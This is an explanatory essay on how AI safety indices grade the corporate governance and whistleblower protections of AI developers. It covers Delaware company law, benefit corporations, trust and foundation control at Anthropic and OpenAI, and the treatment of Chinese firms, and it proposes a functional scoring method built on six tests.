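# Scoring corporate governance and whistleblower protection at AI developers across legal and political systems

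## What governance and whistleblower criteria ask, and the company law they assume

AI safety indices are published scorecards in which outside organisations grade the developers of advanced AI models on how they manage the risks of their work. Much of what an index covers is technical, such as the tests a company runs before it releases a model and the safeguards it builds in. A smaller part concerns the company itself, including who can overrule the chief executive, whether the owners could drop the firm's stated purpose at short notice, and what happens to an employee who reports a danger. These questions of company and employment law grew out of American and British practice, but graders now also put them to companies in Beijing, Hangzhou and Paris.

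One such scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its fourth edition, released in July 2026, graded nine companies. Four are American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI), and a fifth is Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. Three are Chinese: DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud, the Alibaba group's cloud-computing arm. Mistral, a French startup, was new to the list.

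The Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 criteria (it calls them indicators) in six domains, using public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company one letter grade per domain, though not every expert graded every domain. They did not grade individual criteria, and no formula set the weight of each criterion. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores into an overall score.

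Individual grades stay confidential, so nobody outside the panel can tell whether a D in governance came from a company's legal structure or from its whistleblower policy. Because the domains have equal weight, one full letter in governance moves the overall score by about 0.17 points. That could change the order at the bottom of the ranking, where Z.ai finished on 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud on 0.87 in July 2026.

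### The four criteria and the grades

The governance domain has four criteria. For "company structure and mandate", the Future of Life Institute asks whether a company's legal structure, ownership and directors' duties let it put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure when the stakes are high. It focuses on legally binding mechanisms and gives three examples: public benefit corporation status (a US legal form that obliges directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose), a cap on investors' returns, and governance bodies with powers of their own. Anthropic or OpenAI has had each of these arrangements at some point, so a grader who treats the examples as the standard will score those companies well.

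The other three criteria concern whistleblowing. Policy transparency measures how much of a company's whistleblowing policy outsiders can read, from nothing, through fragments, to a full public policy with figures on reports and outcomes. For policy quality, the Institute's staff compare the policy's content with international standards in a 29-item analysis. For reporting culture and track record, they look for documented retaliation, non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid former employees to criticise the company) and departures over safety, and they examine how leaders treat dissent. Signs of good practice include 24 months without a credible retaliation case and an employee survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

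These criteria also rest on legal assumptions. The Institute values a published policy because regulators, journalists and prospective staff can then hold the company to it. It can assess a company's track record only from incidents that somebody has recorded, and the entries for Google, Meta and OpenAI draw on newspaper investigations, employment tribunals and arbitration. The Institute's staff found no reported incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. That could be because the companies behaved well, have few employees, or operate where the press seldom reports such disputes, and graders cannot tell from the grading sheet which explanation is right.

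Two earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from July and December 2025, allow a comparison over time.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Entry under "company structure", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B- | B | Long: benefit corporation, trust, phased board seats |
| OpenAI | C- | C+ | C | Long: foundation control, restructuring, history |
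| Google DeepMind | D | C- | C- | "For-profit company (part of Google)" |
| Meta | D- | D | D+ | "For-profit company" |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D+ | D- | "For-profit company" |
| Z.ai | D+ | D | F | "For-profit company" |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D | F | "For-profit company" |
| xAI | C- | D | F | Medium: benefit status gained and dropped, sale to SpaceX |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F | "For-profit company" |

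The last column is the most useful one for judging these grades. Reviewers received several paragraphs on who appoints the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI and what those directors must pursue, but only a label for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. The label omits who the shareholders and directors are, who can remove the chief executive, and what the charter commits the company to. The companies are partly to blame, since Z.ai was the only one of these four to answer the survey, and it skipped the whistleblowing questions. Still, researchers can often find ownership and board membership in registries and filings without the company's help.

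The Chinese companies' grades fell between December 2025 and July 2026, Z.ai and DeepSeek from D to F and Alibaba Cloud from D+ to D-. This does not establish that the companies' governance got worse. The Future of Life Institute reports that the verdicts on the weaker companies rested largely on missing evidence, and that reviewers disagreed about how to treat it. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reported cases of retaliation. The panel had also changed, as two of December's eight experts had left and one new expert had joined. Comparisons with July 2025 are even less reliable, because that edition's governance domain had a fifth criterion, on lobbying against safety regulation. An F on the grading scale means that governance is "absent or nominal", but the sheet for DeepSeek contained no evidence that it was, only searches that had turned up nothing.

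### The company law behind the structure criterion

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own it. Under the usual American and British arrangement, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A charter sets out the company's purpose and the voting rights attached to its shares. Large American companies tend to register in Delaware, a state with a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, so "company law" in debates about AI developers usually means Delaware law.

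The criterion makes sense only if the board is distinct from management. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not having been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not make the decision last, because the company depended on staff and investors who wanted him back. Scorers should consider this episode when they give full marks for a board's formal right to dismiss the chief executive.

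Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. The Future of Life Institute bases its case for the criterion on these duties, arguing that an ordinary for-profit structure "may legally compel management to prioritize shareholder returns" even when the activity endangers society. The sale of Twitter to Elon Musk in 2022 illustrates one situation where that is right. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on the sale. By his account, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

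When a company is not being sold, the compulsion is much weaker than the Institute's wording suggests. Delaware judges apply the business judgment rule, under which they do not second-guess a decision that informed directors without a personal interest made in good faith. The rule protects a board that holds back a model for six months of testing because an accident could ruin the company. Directors face legal risk if they renounce the shareholders' interest altogether. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence that the controlling owners of the website Craigslist had adopted to protect its community-service culture. British law is a little more explicit about other interests. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, and in doing so must have regard to employees, the community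 and the environment.

A developer's status as a "for-profit company" is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In Delaware or London, the board of such a company is allowed to delay a dangerous release but is not required to. For a company in Hangzhou or Paris, the status does not even establish which duties apply.

One duty in Delaware law comes close to what a safety index scores. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. The Court of Chancery described this duty in 1996, when it approved the settlement of a shareholder suit involving Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The duty is named after the company. Delaware's Supreme Court later gave the rule its current form, under which directors breach their duty of loyalty if they set up no reporting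 system at all, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it.

For two decades shareholders almost never got past the first stage with such a claim. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) improved their chances. In 2015 a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries' plants killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for managers to report on food safety, and no regular discussion of it in the minutes, although managers had received alarming test results. The defendants argued that it was enough that managers had dealt with food regulators, but the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed and let the case proceed. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, the court considered food safety "mission critical" and held that the directors had to make an effort to monitor it themselves.

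An AI developer's closest equivalent of listeria is presumably the danger posed by its own models. If so, Marchand gives a scorer four things to look for: a board committee responsible for model risk, a fixed schedule of reports from management, minutes that record the discussion, and a route by which bad test results reach the directors. It is unclear how far a court would follow the analogy. Delaware judges have been reluctant to treat a bad business risk as a failure of oversight (Citigroup's shareholders lost on this point in 2009, after the mortgage crisis), and successful claims usually involve a company that was breaking the law. New state statutes on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, strengthen the analogy because they make some safety practices legal obligations.

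The duty is limited in other ways too. Only shareholders can sue, on the company's behalf, and they must show bad faith. Any damages go to the company rather than to the people its product harmed. A company can also register in another state. xAI's founders registered it in Nevada, where directors are personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

These criteria assume a company with many small owners, none of whom can choose the board alone. Independent directors matter in such a company because nobody else is watching the managers. Few of the graded companies are owned this way. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, Google's two founders hold most of the votes at its parent, and xAI now belongs to Musk's SpaceX. Where there is a controlling shareholder, meaning an owner or group of owners able to choose the board alone, a director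 can be independent of the managers and still owe the seat to the owner. This makes the criterion on independent directors a poor fit for some Californian companies as well as Chinese ones.

Finally, a charter is binding only if someone has the right to take it to a court that will enforce it. That person is a shareholder in an ordinary American company and the state attorney general in the case of a charity. The difference matters a good deal for the special structures that earn the high grades.

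### Public benefit corporations and the case of xAI

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, says directors have to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose, which is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". In Gadinis's Twitter example, such a charter is meant to spare the directors from having to sell to the highest bidder.

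The Delaware statute gives directors wide latitude in applying the balance. A director whose decision is informed and disinterested meets the duty unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public whom the company's purpose is supposed to benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The form therefore protects a board that picks safety over profit but has very little effect on one that does the reverse. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic similarly keeps wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

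Going public lowered the stake that Anthropic's stockholders need to sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. While the company was private, they needed 2% of one of the most valuable companies in the world, alone or with allies. Since the listing, $2 million of stock is enough. Many pension funds and some individuals could meet that threshold, though they would still face a legal standard that is very forgiving to directors.

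The weakest point of benefit status is how easily a company can give it up. In Delaware, a majority of the voting stock can normally amend the charter to end the status; until 2020 the statute required two thirds. The Future of Life Institute's account of xAI illustrates what can happen when a few people hold the votes. Musk's company began in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit. The next month it amended its charter to become a Nevada benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it amended the charter again and gave up the status without announcing it. xAI still described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation to the court in its lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2024, and again in May 2025, before news of the change came out. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued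 xAI at about $250 billion.

The status lasted thirteen months, and outsiders did not notice it had gone for a year or more. xAI is a single, extreme case, since a company with many shareholders could hardly have acted so quietly. But it shows that benefit status alone is a poor mission lock, meaning a legal arrangement that stops owners or managers from dropping a company's stated purpose at will. A scorer should take the status from a dated copy of the charter, never from the company's description of itself. Nevada also requires benefit corporations to produce annual benefit reports, and a missing report is an early warning that is easy to check for.

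### Control by a trust or a foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI both added a separate body that chooses directors to the benefit corporation form. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit and purpose when a decision will have consequences far beyond the company. The five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and have no financial stake in Anthropic. Sitting trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company.

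According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees manage it for a purpose and not for named beneficiaries. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, which at first let it choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. The Future of Life Institute notes "failsafe" provisions that let a supermajority of stockholders get round the Trust by changing the arrangement, with the required supermajority rising as the Trust's powers grow.

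In July 2026, the Institute's reviewers were reading an outdated entry on Anthropic. Staff had carried it over from the edition from a year earlier, and it still described the Trust's board majority as a future event. Anthropic had announced on 14 April 2026 that, with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, directors chosen by the Trust made up a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust on a public forum, quotes the announcement.

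The structure changed again after the Index came out. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 introduced a new set of five share classes. Only one of them is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table follows the description in Anthropic's filing.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
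| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

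The Trust keeps its majority on the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it chose four of the seven directors in October, and describes it as able to stop company decisions and hard for outsiders to see into. The founders' single Class F share is new, and it lets them decide every general stockholder vote that needs a simple majority, however the public shareholders vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company, that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will be in charge once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body.

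Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which excuse such companies from some requirements, including a majority of independent directors. Yet the founders cannot choose the board alone, so they are not a controlling shareholder in the sense that matters for these criteria. The public shareholders are the ones who have lost influence. Whether that is good for safety depends on the founders, and on what the founders and employees can do jointly against the Trust. Before giving credit for the Trust, a scorer should read in full the clauses on Class E votes and on amending the Class T rights.

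OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit, which later added a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled and that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and free it from the nonprofit's control. Critics wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to argue that this was illegal, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The restructuring of October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of OpenAI Group PBC, with a stake that the company valued at about $130 billion and a right to a larger stake if the valuation rises far enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the organisation, remained a committee of the Foundation.

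The attorneys general had leverage in this case because the controlling body is a charity. In return for their not objecting to the restructuring, OpenAI agreed that its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. This duty is stricter than a benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance interests, and a public authority can enforce it. Anthropic's Trust has no such outside enforcer; the trust agreement lets the company and groups of long-standing stockholders enforce it. However, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group when the new structure began, so the Foundation was to a large extent supervising itself. The Foundation also has an enormous financial interest in OpenAI's growth, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic's.

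In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded reviewers' criticism of OpenAI's new structure, along with their view that a public benefit corporation is better than a pure for-profit one. Benefit status alone requires little, so the Foundation's powers are a better reason to give OpenAI credit. Ortutay still described OpenAI as a public benefit corporation in November 2026.

### How the Index has dealt with Chinese companies

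The Future of Life Institute recognized early on that its criteria might not suit companies in other countries. When Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both failed overall in July 2025, it left their grades unchanged but added a note. It explained that it had scored the companies on norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which it called far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there had less need to regulate themselves, whereas the United States and Britain had no comparable law at that point.

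In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave the reviewers summaries of Chinese regulation, so that they would not judge Chinese evidence by assumptions from countries that rely on voluntary commitments and public documents. The summaries, which the July 2026 edition kept, sort Chinese rules by legal force. National laws and ministry regulations have the most force, and breaking them can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover and the loss of a licence. Local regulations mostly promote the industry and work through subsidies that a company can lose. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but regulators use them to decide whether a company has complied with the binding rules. Drafts and policy documents are not binding, but they show companies where the rules are heading. The Institute suggests that this system may partly explain why voluntary safety commitments are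 scarce in China.

The summaries informed the reviewers but did not change the criteria. They also exposed a disagreement, which more background reading cannot settle, over whether companies should get credit for doing what the law requires. In December the reviewers commended Chinese companies for content labelling and incident reporting, both of which are legally required. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek because their ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership", and it quoted the judgment that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for extreme risks. A rule that the state enforces should count for at least as much as a voluntary promise if an index measures how well the public is protected, but for nothing if it measures what a company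 does beyond its obligations. The Institute has not said which of the two its governance grades measure.

For the governance domain, the summary of Chinese context given to reviewers was a single sentence to the effect that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety. It did not cover Chinese company law, state shareholders or Communist Party committees inside companies. To judge who could overrule DeepSeek's chief executive, reviewers had only that sentence and the words "For-profit company".

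## Restating a criterion as a function and testing a substitute

To find out who could overrule DeepSeek's chief executive, a grader can work out what being a public benefit corporation does for an American company, then look for anything in Hangzhou that does the same job. Knowing only that DeepSeek is not a public benefit corporation does not help. Comparative lawyers, who study how different countries handle the same legal problem, have worked this way for decades. Michaels (2006), in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, gives an example. California law required a French company to insure its workers with a Californian insurer, but the company had insured them in France. An appeal court accepted this because the rule existed to ensure that a solvent insurer covered the workers, and a French insurer could do that too.

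### What comparative lawyers learned

Konrad Zweigert, whose textbook with Hein Kötz made the functional method famous, wrote in 1971 that "the basic methodological principle of all comparative law is that of functionality". On this view, two legal arrangements are comparable if they respond to the same problem, however different they look. Tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, and accident insurance are functional equivalents because both compensate victims. They still differ in other respects, since tort law may also make drivers more careful. Michaels stresses that equivalence holds only for the function being compared.

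Zweigert also presumed that every society has some answer to the problems that all societies face. He expected a lawyer who found none abroad to check whether the question relied on legal concepts from home and whether the search had been wide enough. The same checks are useful before writing "no evidence found" on a grading sheet. But it would be a mistake to presume that every company has an answer, because in some companies nobody can hold back a release.

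The method does not work well for ranking. "Equivalent" means "of equal value", so the function that makes two arrangements comparable cannot also show which is better. Michaels compares how New Zealand and England deal with car accidents. New Zealand's insurance system arguably compensates victims more cheaply, while English tort law arguably does more to deter bad driving. But New Zealand may deter bad drivers through criminal law, so the comparison has to include the costs of criminal law too, and it soon expands to cover both legal systems in full. A scorer can avoid this by using the function only to choose which arrangements to examine, and separate tests to judge how well each one works.

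Company lawyers faced a similar question when global competition seemed likely to spread American governance everywhere. Gilson (2001), in *Globalizing Corporate Governance*, distinguished convergence of form, where countries adopt the same rules, from convergence of function, where different rules come to produce the same result. According to Gilson, American companies relied on the stock market, German and Japanese companies relied on banks, and families controlled many large businesses in Canada and Italy. Yet research from the 1990s found that large companies in the United States, Germany and Japan all tended to replace their top managers after poor results, although different bodies made the decision. Gilson's third route was convergence by contract, where a company whose home country lacks a rule binds itself to a foreign one, for instance by listing its shares in New York.

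National forms have not merged since then. A later survey, *Convergence and Persistence in Corporate Law and Governance*, reviewed attempts to measure convergence by coding national laws and found "divergence in convergence". Graders should therefore expect Chinese and French companies to remain different in form from Delaware ones.

### The procedure and the six tests

The procedure has five steps:

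1. Name the failure that the criterion guards against.
2. State the function in one sentence that mentions no legal form.
3. List the local arrangements that might serve the function. If the company has the form named in the criterion, put that on the list too.
4. Put each arrangement through the six tests.
5. Score the company's best arrangement on one scale with described levels.

A rater should complete and publish the first two steps before looking at any company. Otherwise the rater can too easily write a function that a favoured company already fulfils.

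| Test | Question | The arrangement passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can it stop or delay a release? | It can hold back or withdraw a model without the agreement of the executives who want to release it |
| Independence | Who appoints, pays and removes it? | None of these powers lies with the executives it checks, or with an owner who also runs the company |
| Mandate | Does its remit cover harm from models? | A law or company document makes it responsible for harm to people outside the company, beyond finance, legal compliance and reputation |
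| Information | Does it see test results? | It receives the safety test results before the decision, or can demand them from the people who ran the tests |
| Durability | How easily can those it constrains abolish it? | They cannot abolish it or cut its powers without the consent of somebody outside their own group |
| Evidence of use | Has it ever acted? | A dated record shows that it stopped, delayed or changed a decision that executives wanted to take |

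The answer to each question is "yes", "no" or "not known", with a note of the supporting document or the failed searches. The section on missing evidence covers how to count "not known" in a total.

Authority depends on effects, so the wording of a rule does not settle it. Michaels recalls a trade dispute in which European countries complained that Japan's government, by monitoring its semiconductor makers, was in effect preventing them from exporting below certain prices. Japan answered that monitoring was not a restriction. The panel decided that the formal status of the measures was irrelevant because they worked in the same way as mandatory ones. By the same reasoning, a safety adviser without a formal veto can pass the authority test if there is a record of executives giving way to the adviser when they wanted to go ahead. The power to dismiss the chief executive afterwards is not enough,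 as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

Sometimes one body has the information and another has the power to act on it. A scorer can treat the two as a single arrangement if the informed body can get the other to act, as when a safety committee reports directly to a board that can stop a launch. If the two are not connected, neither makes up for what the other lacks, and the scorer should test them separately.

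| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has a mandate that covers harm from models |
| 1 | Somebody has the mandate but lacks authority or information |
| 2 | The arrangement has mandate, authority and information, but lacks independence or durability |
| 3 | The arrangement passes every test except evidence of use |
| 4 | The arrangement passes all six tests |

A committee that the chief executive could dissolve gets level 2 because dissolving it is at least visible and takes some effort. An adviser whom everybody can ignore gets only level 1. Level 3 does not require evidence of use, since a young committee may not yet have faced a release it should stop.

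### A worked example: "the board has a risk committee"

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has already scored twelve developers on this criterion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria to score the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. One criterion is that the board has a committee overseeing all decisions that involve risk. The scoring guidance was already fairly flexible about form. An audit committee or another designated committee could earn credit, and an active role by the whole board could earn some. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25%, Microsoft and the startup Magic 10%, and the other seven companies 0%.

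A risk committee is meant to prevent a situation in which executives who stand to gain from a release decide on their own that it is safe and the directors find out later, as Blue Bell's shareholders alleged about listeria. The committee has other uses, such as giving busy directors time for a technical subject. Which substitutes are acceptable depends on which failure the criterion is meant to prevent. A good outside adviser would make up for directors' lack of expertise, but would do little about executives whom nobody can overrule.

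Restated as a function, the criterion is that someone who does not answer to the executives launching a model sees its test results before release and can stop or delay the release. To check that the wording does not depend on a particular legal form, a scorer can ask whether a company without a board of directors could satisfy it. Such a company could satisfy this criterion, but not "Independent directors review model risk every quarter," which requires directors. "The company manages risk responsibly" mentions no legal form but is so broad that it excludes almost nothing. Michaels finds the same two faults in sociologists' lists of what societies need, which tend to be either too abstract to use or tied to one kind of society.

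The whole board or its audit committee might serve the function. So might a supervisory board, which German company law separates from the management board, or a trust or foundation that appoints the directors. In a corporate group, it could be the parent's risk committee. In China, it could be a party committee or a director appointed by a state shareholder, both discussed in the next section. Candidates outside the company could include a regulator that must approve a model before its release, or an auditor with a contractual right to block a launch. The list can be long because the tests will remove the weak candidates.

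**The tests.** The table applies them to three arrangements, using the texts that Stelling and colleagues quote and the ownership facts already described.

| Test | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, acting with the board | Naver's board or its risk committee | Anthropic's board, with a majority chosen by the Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes: the board can reverse a decision | Yes: makes the final decision | Yes: a board's general power over the company |
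| Independence | Yes, from executives, but the Foundation's and company's boards overlap | Not known | Yes: the trustees choose most directors |
| Mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes: it approves the safety policy |
| Information | Yes: can require reports | Very little on paper | Yes: receives reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Durability | Yes: executives cannot dissolve it | Not known | Doubtful: founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
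| Evidence of use | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Level | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Naver and OpenAI have the same literal score, 90%, but the tests put them two levels apart. Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or the risk management committee, but Stelling and colleagues gave it only 10% on a separate criterion for regular risk reports to senior managers and the board. A committee that decides without regular reports is in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors. Naver may well have good internal reporting that its framework does not describe, and a single document showing this could raise its level.

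Anthropic's score moves in the other direction. Its board had no designated risk committee, which is why it scored 25%, but the board received the relevant reports, and the Trust now chooses most of its members. Anthropic would reach level 3 if the charter's clauses on employee votes turned out to protect the Trust well. This assessment relies on a framework from May 2025 that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so a scorer would have to check that the board still receives the reports.

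None of the three can reach level 4 on this evidence, because a framework contains promises about what a body will do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they could assess whether companies had written commitments down, but not whether the companies kept them or whether the processes were any good.

OpenAI also shows why a scorer should test each body separately. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews test results and recommends a response. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% as an advisory committee but noted that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without it. On its own, the group would therefore get level 1 for this function. The Future of Life Institute made the same criticism in July 2026, when it recommended removing the leadership's ability to override the group.

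How a rater combines the scores for two oversight bodies can change the companies' ranking. On SaferAI's separate criterion for oversight bodies outside the board, such as a trust or council, Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI and Naver scored 0%. SaferAI averages the two criteria, which puts Anthropic first with 50%, ahead of OpenAI and Naver with 45%. If it treated the bodies as substitutes and counted only the higher score, OpenAI and Naver would lead with 90%, ahead of Anthropic with 75%. SaferAI already takes the higher score for some other criteria, where companies can meet the same objective in different ways. Averaging makes sense if two layers of oversight are better than one, which is plausible. But it also limits a company with an excellent board committee and no outside body to 50%, so a rater should average only if it intends that result.

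SaferAI's own scale has seven levels from 0% to 100%, each with a verbal description. Its researchers say the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. Tying levels to named tests reduces this problem. Graders can still disagree, but they have to say which test they disagree about.

### Four ways to score a company from another legal system

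**Literal scoring** checks whether the company has the form that the criterion names. It is quick, different graders usually reach the same answer, and companies know exactly what to change. Its weaknesses are familiar from the governance ratings that academics and shareholder advisers built for companies around the world. *The Elusive Quest for Global Governance Standards* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2009) examined three of the most influential: the Corporate Governance Quotient, which rated companies, and two academic indices of how well national law protects investors. More than a hundred studies had used the academic indices.

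All three applied the same standards whether or not a company had a controlling shareholder, and Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that this cannot work. Their simplest example is takeover defences, which help determine whether an outsider can buy control of a company with many small owners and replace its managers. If a company has a majority owner, no outsider can take control unless that owner agrees, so the defences make no difference and a score that penalises them is meaningless. Some arrangements that protect outside investors in one type of company harm them in the other.

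Bebchuk and Hamdani wrote about protecting investors, but the same problem applies to safety. A rule that lets shareholders remove directors at any time restrains the managers of a company with many small owners. At Meta, the same rule gives more power to Mark Zuckerberg, the person a safety criterion should restrain most. Tingle (2024) goes further, arguing that governance scores show no correlation with companies' performance and measure only noise. That argument is about performance rather than safety, but graders who agree on a literal score may still be agreeing about something that does not matter.

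**Literal scoring with a context note** is roughly what the Future of Life Institute does. It tells its experts to apply absolute standards regardless of a company's size or location, and in July 2026 it added summaries of state laws in California, New York and Illinois to those of Chinese regulation. This approach gives readers context and keeps scores comparable from one edition to the next. However, the note doesn't specify how much the context should change a grade, and the Institute states that its summaries of Western rules set no grading thresholds. One expert may raise a Chinese company's grade because of the note while another ignores it, and most people who quote the grade will leave the note out.

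A rater using **a separate rubric for each country** measures each company against what is normal or possible in its home country. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, has used a version of this. According to the *Internet Appendix* to a study of its ratings, a company's overall score was the decile in which its points fell among companies in the same region. Local experts can write such rubrics well, and companies tend to find them fair. But the best company in a region with weak governance gets the same score as the best in a region with strong governance. This is a serious defect in a safety index, because a model can do the same damage abroad wherever its developer is based. There are also too few AI developers for regional ranks to mean much.

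Companies are better divided by whether they have a controlling shareholder than by country. Bebchuk and Hamdani recommend a separate method for each type. In his reply, *Corporate Governance Ratings*, Khanna (2009) found considerable support for this distinction in existing research, and proposed subsidiary rankings for other features of a country or company. When Bebchuk and Hamdani wrote, most listed companies in the United States and Britain had no controlling shareholder, while controlled companies were the norm in most other countries. Since the mid-2000s, controlled companies with two classes of shares have returned, above all in the United States, and are now among the largest in the world (Pargendler 2021). A rubric for "American companies" would therefore have to cover both types. The six tests do this through the independence test, which a director does not pass if they owe their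 seat to an owner running the company.

**Functional scoring**, the procedure described above, lets a rater compare companies across legal systems, give credit for unfamiliar arrangements and notice when a familiar one is empty. The list of candidates is open, so it can include protections from another branch of law. For instance, *A Response to Brian Cheffins* (Opinio Juris, 2010) explains that British shareholders have stronger governance rights than American ones, but that American procedure and company law give shareholders other advantages in court. Similarly, *National Governance Bundles and Corporate Agency Costs* groups governance factors into bundles because ranking countries on one or a few factors cannot capture the differences between them.

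Testing substitutes by function takes more work and more judgement, and judgement leads to disagreement. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) reports that providers of environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings often disagree about the same company. It contrasts these ratings with credit ratings, which assess a single dimension. To gain the advantage of assessing one dimension at a time, a rater can publish a level for each function and the answers to the six tests behind it, alongside any overall governance grade.

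Functional scoring is the best choice for company structure and board oversight, and printing the literal result beside it takes almost no extra work. Literal scoring is good enough where the public needs the form itself. For example, whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy can be scored literally, because an unpublished policy cannot inform outsiders.

### Objections to functional scoring

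A lenient grader can find an equivalent for almost anything. If a company has no risk committee, the grader might accept its founder's reputation for caution or government oversight as a substitute. The older literature gives this worry some support. In *The Functionalism of Legal Origins*, Michaels discusses research that traces countries' economic success to the origins of their legal systems, and notes that functionalists tend to become apologists for the status quo. It is hard to call any institution useless if every institution exists because it serves a function.

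The best reply is to drop Zweigert's presumption and put the burden of proof on the substitute. A cautious founder fails the independence test because the founder is the person the function is meant to check. A watchful government passes only if a grader can name the authority, the rule and the test results it receives. This solves most of the problem, but someone still has to choose the function, and a loosely worded one will let weak arrangements through. Publishing the wording in advance lets others criticize that choice.

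The tests are not neutral either, because they assume that people should not be the only judges of their own work and that a safeguard is better if its targets cannot remove it. Someone who defends a system in which the same leadership runs companies and supervises them might reject those assumptions. An index of safety governance has to take a side on them. Michaels similarly describes evaluation in general as ultimately a policy decision under uncertainty.

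Lawyers are more likely to object that legal form is valuable because it binds. A charter or trust deed still applies when the founder changes their mind, and someone can enforce it in court. An understanding between a company and a ministry may be just as strong today but could end within a month.

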